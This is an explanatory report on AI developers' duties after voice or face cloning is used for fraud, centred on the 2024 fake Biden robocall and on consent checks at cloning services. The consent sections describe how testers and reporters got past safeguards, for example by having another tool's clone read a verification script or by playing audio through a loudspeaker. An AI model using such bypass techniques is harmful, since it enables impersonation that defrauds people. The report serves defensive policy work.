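# What AI developers should do after their voice or video tools are used to impersonate someone

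## Who can act when a cloned voice or face is used to deceive

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech, called a voice clone, that sounds like a particular real person. Video models do the same for a face. Audiobook publishers, dubbing studios and people who have lost their speech to illness use these tools. Criminals also use them to pose as a grandchild in trouble, a chief executive requesting an urgent payment or a politician advising voters. They have done so since at least 2019, when a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 abroad on orders that seemed to come from the manager's boss. Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) recounts that case in a letter to ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company, along with the January 2024 calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire residents not to vote.

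Several parties could act after an impersonation. One is the developer, the company that builds the voice or video model and offers it as an online service or a download. The developer may be the last to hear of the impersonation, and its options depend on how the tool works and what records the tool leaves.

### From a sample to a recording

A customer opens an account with the service and uploads a sample of the voice they want to copy, which can be short. Interviews, conference talks and company videos all work, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), so a sample is easy to find for anyone with a public role. Many services then ask whether the customer has the right to use the voice, and accept the answer without checking it.

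The service already runs a general speech model trained on recordings of many speakers. It uses the new sample to compute numbers that capture what is distinctive about that voice (roughly, its pitch, timbre and accent) and stores them under the customer's account. Some services also retrain part of the model on a longer sample to get a closer likeness. When the customer types text, the model uses the stored numbers to generate speech that resembles the target voice, and the service returns an audio file.

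Typing is too slow for a phone conversation, so a fraudster can use live conversion instead. The fraudster speaks into a microphone, and the software changes the voice but keeps the words and timing. Hassan's letter cites the security firm NCC Group, whose researchers found in September 2025 that people with little money or technical skill could get the tools to do this.

Video tools work similarly. The customer supplies a photograph or footage, and the model learns the face. One kind of tool animates the face to match a new soundtrack. Another tracks an actor's movements and replaces the actor's face with the target's, frame by frame, fast enough for a video call. Il Post describes a 2024 fraud in which a Hong Kong firm lost $25 million after an employee, suspicious of a written request, joined a video call and saw a fake head of finance confirm it.

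A developer that runs the model on its own computers can have a record of who opened the account, how they paid, what sample they uploaded, what they typed, and when it sent them the file. None of this is apparent from the recording that reaches the victim.

### Who holds what

After the deception the useful facts lie scattered among parties who may never have dealt with one another.

| Party | What it usually holds | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
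|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The customer's account, payment details, uploaded sample and request history | Check whether its system made the recording, suspend the account, save the records | The places where copies have spread |
| Platform (a site or app where someone posts the recording) | The posted copies and the uploader's account | Remove or label the copies | The tool that made them |
| Carrier (the phone company) | The route of the call | Trace and block calls | The sound of the call |
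| Bank | The payment and the receiving account | Recall or freeze the money | The conversation that led to the payment |
| Victim | The recording, if there is one, with phone numbers, messages and times | Alert everyone else | The caller's identity |

When a fake video of a candidate is posted online, anyone can send a copy to the developer. But a live call to a bank or a grandmother leaves no audio unless someone recorded it. Without audio, the developer has little to search for beyond a time, a name and the victim's memory of what the voice said. If the call went through a messaging app, the company that runs the app takes on the phone carrier's role.

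When a reseller offers the developer's model inside its own product, the ability to act is split between the two companies. The reseller knows its customers, but the developer sees only requests made under the reseller's account, perhaps by thousands of people at once. The developer can still search its history for a recording, but it then has to ask the reseller for a name. The only account it can suspend on its own authority is the reseller's, and suspending it would also cut off every honest customer. A contract requiring the reseller to tag each request with a customer number would fix much of this.

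If a fraudster uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's servers, the developer has no account to suspend and no history to search. Any records that exist are on the fraudster's own computer.

### How large the losses are

The most widely used figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. For 2025 it lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to online crime of all kinds. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the bureau had never reported AI-related complaints separately before, so the figures can't show a trend. People over 60 are a common target of such schemes, and AARP, the American association for older people, puts older adults' share of the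 AI-related losses at $352 million.

The $893 million covers more than cloned voices and faces. About $632 million of it went to investment scams, where the AI may be a cloned celebrity in an advertisement or equally a chatbot that writes to thousands of people at a time. The categories closest to voice impersonation are far smaller. Businesses lost about $30 million to AI-related "business email compromise", the bureau's label for fraud that tricks staff into sending payments, and that sum includes text-only fakes. "Distress" calls, in which a relative seems to beg for help, account for just over $5 million. The sums in these calls are small because the money comes from families. Hassan's letter, for example, describes a man who went to prison for taking around $20,000 from three New Hampshire households.

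The count is also surely too low. It includes only crimes that victims reported and knew or suspected involved AI, and the FBI notes that many victims do not realise AI was used. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's corresponding number, so the $6.3 billion looks like the same complaints scaled up for under-reporting rather than independent evidence about AI.

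### Two large frauds without a named tool

Fideuram is the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. In February 2026, its then chairman received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the group's chief executive and asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A phone call followed from someone who sounded like a senior lawyer the chairman knew personally. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice; the bank declined to comment. Emails made to look like the law firm's then supplied the account numbers, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), and the finance department sent about €95 million.

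Banks responded quickly to the transfers. According to a Milan court's seizure decree, recounted in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), eleven transfers left between 23 and 25 February, and a Portuguese bank raised the alarm on 25 February. Reuters instead credits Fideuram with spotting the irregularities. A bank in China returned more than €40 million, and a Milan judge seized another €13 million still held at a Portuguese bank. Between €36 million and €39.5 million, depending on the source, is missing after being converted into cryptocurrency.

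The American case follows the same pattern. On 5 November 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men, whom police had arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom over the summer and whose extradition is pending. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) calls artificial intelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) details the release. Prosecutors allege that between 2024 and 2026 the group contacted employees using their chief executive's voice or face, told them about a confidential deal, and referred them to fake lawyers at well-known firms, one of whom gave the order to wire the money. The alleged total is more than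 $129 million. The release lists six victims, including two hospital systems and a pet food company, whose losses add up to about $31.9 million. No court has yet tested these allegations.

A single alleged ring took that total over roughly two years in several countries. It is more than four times what American businesses reported losing to AI-related payment fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's tables.

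Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale do not identify the tool used in the Fideuram fraud, and the Justice Department's release, by Bot Mutiny's reading, neither names the technology nor explains how the imitation worked. Investigators may know more than they have published. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether these voices came from a commercial service with full records, a reseller, or a downloaded model on a laptop, so they cannot tell whether any developer could have helped.

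The two cases suggest that a developer can help more with a long-running scheme than with a quick theft. A developer could have done little about the €95 million, which was gone in three days and which only banks could freeze. Banks can do a lot if they are told in time. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents of fraud of every kind, involving $1.16 billion, and got 58% of the money frozen. But in a scheme that ran for two years against one company after another, suspending an account or preserving a payment record after an early victim might have spared a later one, provided the group was using a service that keeps accounts.

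### Why a developer might have to act

Being able to help and being obliged to help are separate matters, and an obligation can have four quite different sources.

A statute binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a court or regulator can enforce it. But most of the law that applies to these frauds applies to the impersonator. The New York indictment charges three individuals with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. Whether a statute also applies to the company that supplied the voice depends on the country and on what the company is supposed to do.

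Contract is narrower. A developer's usage policy is part of its agreement with the customer, and ElevenLabs's policy forbids scams and cloning a child's voice. Such a clause gives the company the right to ban a fraudster, but the victim, who never signed the agreement, usually can't enforce it. Agreements between businesses can also settle who pays when a customer misuses the product, and Hassan asks ElevenLabs whether its agreements do.

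Companies also make promises to the public. ElevenLabs says it keeps a list of "no-go voices" belonging to certain public figures, which its service should refuse to clone. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise, as Hassan does by asking what percentage of attempts the block catches. Breaking it may harm only the company's reputation, unless the promise misled people in a way that is punishable under consumer law.

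The remaining argument is moral and rests on the developer's ability to help, not on a law or a promise. If someone is suffering a serious harm that is likely to continue or to affect others, and only the developer has a record or control that would reduce it with little burden to itself, the developer ought to use it. The developer has a stronger reason to help than a bystander would, because it supplied the voice and was paid for it.

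An online service is more involved in its customers' deceptions than a printer manufacturer is in forged letters. The service makes each recording on its own computers at the customer's request, whereas the manufacturer has no control over a printer after selling it. The comparison is therefore weak support for the claim that the service owes victims nothing. A better objection is that a duty to help could require too much surveillance. A company can help more if it records more about its customers, so without some limit the argument would imply that it should listen to everything they make. The limit has to come from the premise about the burden of helping, which must include honest customers' loss of privacy as well as the company's expenses. Open-weight models raise a different difficulty. A developer that has given up all control can do almost nothing after a model is misused, so it seems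 to owe almost nothing, which rewards giving up control. The natural answer is that its duty arises earlier, when it decides whether and how to release the model.

### The order of a response

A developer's response has a rough sequence, in which most steps depend on the ones before.

1. Before any incident, check customers, keep usable records and mark the output so that someone can recognise it later.
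2. Notice the misuse, or take in a report of it, and decide how urgent it is.
3. Establish which system made the recording and then which account, a task known as attribution.
4. Stop the user, and where necessary block the voice or change the feature that made the abuse possible.
5. Help to get copies removed from the platforms that carry them.
6. Preserve and hand over evidence, and tell victims, authorities and the public what happened.

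The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) records that Hassan sent similar letters to three other companies, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Her questions to ElevenLabs cover much of this list: monitoring, bans, how the company keeps banned users from returning, reports to the police, and watermarks (signals hidden in the sound that a matching detector can find). She did not ask about removing copies or contacting victims.

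The order of these steps can change in urgent cases. If money is being transferred, the bank needs to be warned even if the fake has not yet been attributed. A developer that closes an account before copying its records may delete evidence.

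## A worked case: the fake Biden call of January 2024

Nobody outside the investigation knows which tool the Fideuram callers used, but the public knows far more about the New Hampshire calls: who ordered the recording, who made it, on which service, and, to within a few days, when that service closed the account. We can therefore compare what a developer did with what it could have done. Much of the detail comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined the man behind the calls.

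### 19 to 23 January: the calls

That man was Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience. One of his clients that winter was Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. Phillips's campaign denied involvement, and Kramer said it knew nothing of the plan.

On Friday 19 January Kramer asked a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, to make about 25,000 automated calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician he knew who was familiar with AI software, and by 10:13 he had two versions back in Biden's voice. Carpenter told his side a month later in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). He said the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

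The message urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in Tuesday's primary, where party members choose their nominee, would stop them from voting for president later. Kramer also had the caller ID falsified, or "spoofed", to show the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. Voice Broadcasting began placing the calls on Sunday evening and had made 9,581 by 7:12.

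The first warning came at 6:17, when a man rang the former chair about a political call he had just received from that number. Ten more calls from strangers had come in by about eight. The former chair left dinner to start correcting the story and reported the calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning, 22 January. NBC News broke the story the same day, and the attorney general announced an investigation. Kramer texted Carpenter a link to the news with the message "Shhhhhhh", and Carpenter deleted their emails at Kramer's request.

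ElevenLabs's chance to protect these voters came either when Carpenter cloned the voice or in the 32 hours between the finished audio and the first call. Closing the account on Sunday night would have been too late, because the calling took about an hour. But the company had few people to spot one bad file. In Murphy, Metz and Bergen's *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* (2024), its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, says five of its 40 staff worked on moderation. The service had produced more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. Five people listening through every working hour could have heard about 1% of it.

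### 22 to 25 January: tracing the audio

Murphy and colleagues, reporting for Bloomberg, got a copy of the call from the attorney general's office on 22 January. They ran it through ElevenLabs's "speech classifier", a public web tool that estimates how likely it is that the company's system produced a clip, and got a result of 2%. Tuquero repeated the test for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in March, after Carpenter's confession, and again got 2%, with the label "very unlikely" (*AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, 2024).

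Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, published a different answer on 25 January. Its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), describes the method in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*. The software first removed silence, noise and music and reduced the audio to telephone quality, so that the analysis would not rely on frequencies a phone line doesn't carry. It then cut the 39-second clip into 155 quarter-second segments, and a neural network scored each one from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the scores fell below Pindrop's threshold of 0.3 and stayed there.

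In the clip, signs of synthesis were strong in words with many hissing consonants, such as "preference" and "difference", and in sentences Biden had probably never spoken, like the offer to press two to be removed from the list. There were few signs in "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of his.

Those scores show that a machine made the voice, but not which tool was used. To identify the tool, Pindrop used its network to condense the traces into a set of numbers, which it calls a "fakeprint", and compared it with 122 text-to-speech systems, which turn typed text into speech. Pindrop concluded that there was a 99% likelihood that the maker had used "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components".

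A rival product built from similar parts could give the same match, so the result gave ElevenLabs a reason to search its records but could not identify the customer. The 99% figure comes from a private model, and Balasubramaniyan gives no error rate for it.

As a check, Pindrop ran its cleaned audio through ElevenLabs's classifier, which rated it 84% likely to have come from ElevenLabs. Murphy and colleagues got the same figure with Pindrop's copy, although the classifier had all but ruled out ElevenLabs when they used the attorney general's recording. A moderator on ElevenLabs's support forum explained that the classifier could recognise the company's audio only from the raw file, and Balasubramaniyan agreed. Carpenter and Kramer had that file, but voters, reporters and the attorney general had only recordings of the phone call, and the classifier that ElevenLabs offered to outsiders failed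 on those.

A second expert, Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo, also concluded that ElevenLabs's software had probably made the clip. He based that view at least partly on running a copy through the same classifier, which weakens his finding as independent support. Hafiz Malik used a different method. According to UM-Dearborn, his university, he compares a suspect clip with a model of the real speaker built from hundreds of hours of genuine recordings. Malik judged the call a fake, but his method is not designed to identify the tool that made it.

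Pindrop stood to gain from being first to identify the tool, which is a reason to treat the 99% figure with some care. The day after the identification, it started work with YouMail, which monitors robocalls, and the two companies later launched a joint service to screen election calls. Pindrop also formed a partnership with Respeecher, another voice-cloning company, according to Biometric Update's *Maker confesses to Biden audio deepfakes flagged by Pindrop*. But its conclusion has held up, because Carpenter later said he had used ElevenLabs and gave NBC News what he said was the original file.

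### 26 January: the account

On 26 January Murphy and colleagues reported in Bloomberg that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. On the record, the company said only that it could not comment on specific incidents and that it took misuse "extremely seriously". The other details, including the suspension, came from one unnamed person, who said ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week, investigated, traced the recording to its creator and suspended the user.

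Carpenter later showed NBC News that ElevenLabs had closed his old account with the message "We have closed your account due to unusual activity." He said this happened days after the first news story. The closure is well supported, but the claim about the tracing still depends on the unnamed source, since neither the message nor the public statement mentions Biden. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if the company had closed that account that week for another reason.

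How ElevenLabs found the account is not public. In a notice about its election safeguards, ElevenLabs wrote that it had "always" been able to trace content to the account that generated it. If so, it may not have needed Pindrop. News outlets published the wording of the call on 22 January, and a company that stores its customers' text in searchable form could have searched for that wording the same day.

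The suspension came at most four days after the first reports. That was too late for the primary on 23 January, but it could have affected anything Kramer ordered next. Carpenter said he had already made two fakes of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice for Kramer, apparently for telephone polls.

ElevenLabs should also have known who its customer was, or at least whose card had paid, because it required a credit card for voice cloning. Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether ElevenLabs gave those details to New Hampshire. The FCC's order relies on subpoenaed records from Kramer, Carpenter and the companies that handled the calls. It cites only Pindrop's post and the NBC News story for the claim that Carpenter used ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs may have helped investigators privately, but the order contains no sign of it.

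### February: a new block and a confession

ElevenLabs had previously allowed clones of politicians as long as listeners could tell they were hearing parody. It changed this policy in February 2024, according to Nover's *Hello?*. The company's "no-go voices" list began with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. ElevenLabs also made explicit that political robocalls impersonating someone break its terms.

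Reporters got past ElevenLabs' new block and cloned Biden's voice, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*.

The first version was narrow even as written. Graham was not running for president in 2024, so a list of presidential candidates would not have stopped Carpenter's two earlier jobs. In January, Balasubramaniyan had proposed a broader remedy, verifying that consent for a clone comes from the person whose voice it is. That would protect people too obscure for any list, but it would make the tools somewhat less convenient for every honest customer.

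ElevenLabs widened its rules before the November election. *An update on our preparation for elections* describes a ban on all political campaigning with the company's tools, software that looks for political content, and a block covering hundreds of politicians and celebrities. The update does not mention the Biden call or give the number of attempts the block stops, which Senator Hassan was still asking for in 2026.

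Investigators, meanwhile, used phone records to trace the call in 17 days, although Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace it because he had spoofed the number. They worked back from carrier to carrier and identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had first put many of the calls on the network. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying such traffic. Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting had used, answered a subpoena the next day and identified Kramer as the client.

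The voice evidence might have been faster to trace. If the unnamed source is right, ElevenLabs had found the account by 26 January, 12 days before Life Corporation answered. A prompt referral could have led investigators to Carpenter, and through him to Kramer, while the two were still trying to hide their involvement. It would also have helped protect against losing the emails Carpenter deleted. The FCC obtained copies from Kramer in March, but a more careful culprit might have destroyed those too.

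Carpenter went public on 23 February. He said he had believed the campaigns had authorised the voices, and he showed NBC News his text messages and payment records. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later and presented the calls as a warning about AI.

### May 2024 to November 2025: the penalties

The proceedings against Kramer ended very differently, although he admitted arranging the calls.

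The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It started at $1,000 per call, doubled that because the conduct was deliberate and serious, and applied the rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people and as a reason for a heavier penalty. He never contested the fine, but he told the Associated Press that he would not pay it (*New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

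The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo under its caller-ID rules. In August 2024 the carrier settled, agreeing to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly. Lingo told the agency it had carried 3,978 of the calls, CyberScoop reported.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Steven Kramer with 26 counts, half for voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). Twenty-two counts went to trial, and a jury acquitted him of all of them on 13 June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the voter-suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a straw poll without the national party's approval. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The jury may have accepted these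 arguments without doubting that Kramer had arranged the calls.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had sued Kramer and the three phone companies in March 2024. Lingo left the case by agreement in March 2025, and Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation accepted a court-approved settlement in May. Kramer never appeared in the case. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found him liable on all four claims, which were brought under two federal laws (the Voting Rights Act and a law on robocalls) and two state election laws. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and needed less proof. The report recommended damages of $2,500 for each of the three voters, all of whom had recognised the fake and voted anyway, and tripled the amount to $7,500 because Kramer had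 acted knowingly.

The judge accepted the recommendation in November 2025, as The Center Square reported. The order also permanently bars Kramer from running deceptive AI robocalls about elections, according to the League of Women Voters.

No charge, fine or claim against ElevenLabs appears in the records of these proceedings. The FCC identified the company as the source of the software but took no action against it, the state indicted only Kramer, and the voters did not sue the company. When the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced the indictment, it said it was still investigating other parties who might be responsible, but did not name any.

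The most likely explanation is the laws they were using. The statutes in these cases govern phone calls and elections, and apply to people who place calls, carry them or try to keep others from voting. The FCC also ruled on 8 February 2024 that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI voices, but that ruling also restricts callers. Lingo supplied a service that Kramer misused, much as ElevenLabs did, but Lingo was a carrier and had specific duties under the FCC's rules.

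### The response, step by step

In this table "late" means after the calls had gone out.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Take payment details | Done | Voice cloning required a credit card |
| Check permission to clone the voice | Not done | Carpenter cloned a sitting president's voice for $1 |
| Keep records linking audio to an account | Done | ElevenLabs's own statement, which the account closure supports |
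| Give outsiders a way to recognise the output | Done | The classifier was public, but it scored the phone recording at 2% |
| Notice the misuse | Done late | Outsiders raised the alarm, and the unnamed source has ElevenLabs investigating that week |
| Trace the recording to an account | Done late | By 26 January, according to the unnamed source |
| Close the account | Done late | Days after the first story, according to Carpenter |
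| Block the voice | Done late | February 2024, and 404 Media got past the block |
| Help to remove copies | Not known | No public account of any attempt |
| Hand over evidence | Not known | The FCC's order cites nothing from ElevenLabs |
| Warn the people called | Not known | The calling firm, not ElevenLabs, had the list of numbers |
| Explain publicly what happened | Not done | ElevenLabs declined to discuss the incident, and its election notices leave it out |

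## Before an incident: customer checks, records and marks in the output

ElevenLabs could close Carpenter's account within days of the Biden call because it had taken a card payment and linked audio to accounts before anyone complained. It had not checked whether Biden agreed to the clone, and the classifier it offered the public failed on a phone recording. A developer can't fix omissions like these after an incident, because the fraudster already has the file and a customer who signed up under a false name won't later supply the real one.

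### Knowing the customer

Many voice services ask for little more than an email address, which a fraudster can set up in a minute under any name. A payment card is better because the bank has usually checked who the cardholder is, and investigators with a court order can ask for the name. Stolen and prepaid cards make this less reliable. An identity document with a live photograph connects the account to a real person more reliably, but it costs more because the developer pays for every check. The developer must also protect the passport scans from theft, and some honest customers have no document or won't show one to a voice app. Criminals can also buy stolen documents and use face-swapping software to pass the photograph check.

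ElevenLabs faced this choice early in 2023, when users of the message board 4chan used cloned celebrity voices to read out racist and Nazi texts. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that the company considered asking for payment details, asking for full identification, or checking every cloning request by hand. It chose the first, which was the cheapest. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* reports that ElevenLabs blamed "free anonymous accounts" and moved cloning to its paid plans, which is probably why Carpenter had to enter card details a year later.

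The price itself deters almost nobody. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* remarks that $5 is not much of a barrier, and a fraudster hoping for $20,000 will readily pay it. Charging is useful because the payment leaves a trail, but only if nobody can use the tool without paying.

Speechify, a text-to-speech company, may have left a gap in its customer checks. Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, describes its tests of the company's products in a *Draft Complaint* (2026) addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. The testers could open accounts with any name and email address. Speechify Studio, the version for making voiceovers, lets only paying customers use cloned voices, from $19 a month. But the testers found that a voice cloned in Studio also worked in the free version of Speechify's ordinary reading product. These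 are the group's allegations, not a regulator's findings.

ElevenLabs now says in *Safety* that it vets customers when they sign up, without explaining how. For an ordinary cloning plan, a payment card and a confirmed phone number seem proportionate. Requiring identity documents is easier to justify for live voice conversion and very large volumes, where one bad customer can do far more damage and most honest customers are businesses used to such checks.

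### Proving that the speaker agreed

A developer may know who its customer is but not whether the person in the uploaded sample has consented. Two consumer investigations tested how companies handle this problem.

In 2024, Proof News reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice with eight tools for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and LOVO asked the user to tick a box. VoCloner had only sparse terms limiting it to non-commercial use. Descript and Veed required the user to read a script into the microphone and used transcription to check the words, so a clip from the internet would fail. The reporters got past both by having a clone from another service read the script aloud, which PlayHT's free version made especially convenient. Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, made customers go through its staff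 to get a clone and required a signed agreement.

Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called the workaround "an unrealistic use case", arguing that anyone who could use it already had the clone they wanted. That is a fair point about a criminal who needs only a short audio message, but it is less convincing for one who wants better sound than the first tool gives, or a feature that only the stricter service has. His argument also implies that the weakest company in the market sets the level of protection for everyone.

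Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, ran the second investigation. Its head of technology policy explained the design to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025). The researchers picked six companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards, then tried to clone a colleague's voice at each one using publicly available audio. The prices in the table and the details of the testers' results at Resemble AI and Descript come from NBC Miami.

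| Company | Check on consent | Account and price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick box | $5 | Cloned from public audio |
| Speechify | Tick box | Name or email, free | Cloned from public audio |
| PlayHT | Tick box | Name or email, free | Cloned from public audio |
| Lovo | Tick box | Name or email, free | Cloned from public audio |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 | Cloned by playing a recording to the microphone |
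| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Name or email, free | Harder, though another tool's clone could read the statement |

The two accounts differ on how many companies failed. Brookman groups Resemble AI with Descript as companies that made misuse harder, and says the researchers easily made clones with the other four companies' tools. NBC Miami reports that five companies had safeguards that were easy to bypass. Resemble AI did have a check, but the researchers got past it by playing audio through a loudspeaker, so the higher number is more useful for judging whether the check would stop a fraudster.

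The six companies were chosen for their variety, so they aren't a representative sample of the market. The test shows how easy misuse was but didn't measure how often it happened. However, a service that accepts a ticked box when the person being copied is a cooperative colleague would also accept it when that person is a stranger.

#### What a live reading has to test

A script-reading check has several parts, and a developer that leaves one out has left a way in.

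1. The service writes a new sentence for each request, so that no old recording can contain it. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from a company that hosts AI models, recommends that the speaker also name the model and say outright that they consent.
2. The speaker reads it into the microphone within a short time. The service doesn't accept an uploaded file.
3. Software transcribes the reading and compares it with the sentence.
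4. The service compares the voice in the reading with the voice in the uploaded sample, and checks that the two are close enough to belong to one person.
5. A detector looks for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker or a speech model.

According to the Consumer Federation, Speechify Studio omitted the third step, displaying a script but accepting a clip of somebody saying something else. If NBC Miami's description is right, the second and fifth steps failed at Resemble AI. The fourth step ties the consent to the voice being cloned. Without it, a fraudster could upload a politician's speech and read the script in their own voice. The fifth step is the least certain because, as Hugging Face admits, another text-to-speech system could still produce a matching phrase.

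These checks can also delay or exclude honest customers. According to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, a user who fails every attempt must wait 24 hours or ask support to intervene, and the company's advice includes making the live reading sound like the uploaded audio. People who have lost their speech to illness can't do this and may have only old recordings, so requiring a live reading would shut out the customers with the best reason to want a clone. A developer needs a slower route for them, in which a member of staff reviews the evidence.

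#### What has changed since the tests

PlayHT closed at the end of 2025, after Meta bought it in July of that year, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs.

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a much stronger check called "Voice CAPTCHA", which compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a script that changes each time. But the company already had a check of that name in 2024, when a spokesperson told Proof News that it applied to the professional version, then $99 a month. Its safety page still mentions technical verification only for Professional Voice Cloning. Fora Soft, a software firm, lists that product from $22 a month in November 2026 and says customers can use it only for their own voice; anyone else must make and verify a clone on their own account and then share it. The quicker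 "instant" clone starts at $6. Unless ElevenLabs has extended the live check without saying so, the cheaper product, which Consumer Reports tested, still relies on the user's promise. In her Joint Economic Committee letter, Senator Hassan asks when the company requires live audio and why it doesn't always do so.

The evidence on Speechify is mixed. The Consumer Federation found the tick box still in use in 2026. In Speechify Studio, its testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone deliver the message from the New Hampshire robocall, two years after that message had become notorious. But Speechify has also published instructions for a new consent procedure for programmers who build its cloning into their own products. The programmer submits the speaker's full name and receives a phrase that works once and soon expires. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the programmer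 submits the recording with the request for the clone. As described, this procedure is close to what Consumer Reports recommended, but it is unclear whether the same check covers Studio.

### Records that can find a recording

The developer also needs to log each recording its tools generate. Any online service already keeps most of the fields below for billing or troubleshooting, but the developer needs to store them together in a form that staff can search.

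| Field | Use after an impersonation |
|---|---|
| Account and payment reference | Leads towards a person |
| Time and network address | Narrows the search when a victim knows only when the call came |
| Input text | Lets staff search for the words a victim remembers |
| Voice used, with its sample and proof of consent | Finds everything else made with the same clone |
| Model and version | Shows which detector to use |
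| Fingerprint and watermark number | Matches a copy to the original |
| Reseller's customer number | Shows which of a reseller's users to ask about |

Programmers often identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, but changing a single bit produces a different hash. A recording of the Biden message from a phone line would therefore not have matched the original file's hash. An acoustic fingerprint summarises the pattern of sound over time, as song-recognition apps do, so a compressed or trimmed copy can still have a fingerprint close to the original's.

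In live voice conversion, the input is the user's own speech, so a recording of a fraudster's input would be excellent evidence. But keeping recordings of the input would also mean recording the private conversations of every honest user. A developer would do better to keep the account, the times and the target voice by default, and record more only once it has grounds for suspicion.

Companies can store their customers' audio fairly easily. The 100 years of audio that ElevenLabs' customers produced in the 12 months before the Biden call would take up about 50 terabytes at ordinary MP3 quality, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Privacy is the bigger problem, because customers type unpublished novels, medical news and messages to their families into these services, and a thief or a nosy employee could read whatever the company keeps.

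The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. It recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest but sets no fixed retention period, so the developer has to choose one and defend it. Illinois's biometric privacy law is more specific about voiceprints, which are measurements that identify a person by voice. A company must get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and must destroy it once the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. The victim of a clone has had no dealings with the company and has not given written consent. It is debatable whether the numbers inside a cloning model count as a voiceprint, but a developer that keeps them to help a victim might have to defend that choice.

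The cases already described suggest how long to keep records. Carpenter came forward 34 days after he made the Biden recording, so a service that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no records to confirm his confession. The alleged New York ring operated for about two years. As a defensible compromise, a developer could keep the full text for around six months and the fingerprint, time and account reference for about two years, encrypting the text and logging every search of it. This would delete most customers' text fairly quickly but keep enough to connect an old recording with an account. When a credible report arrives, the developer should exempt the relevant records from deletion.

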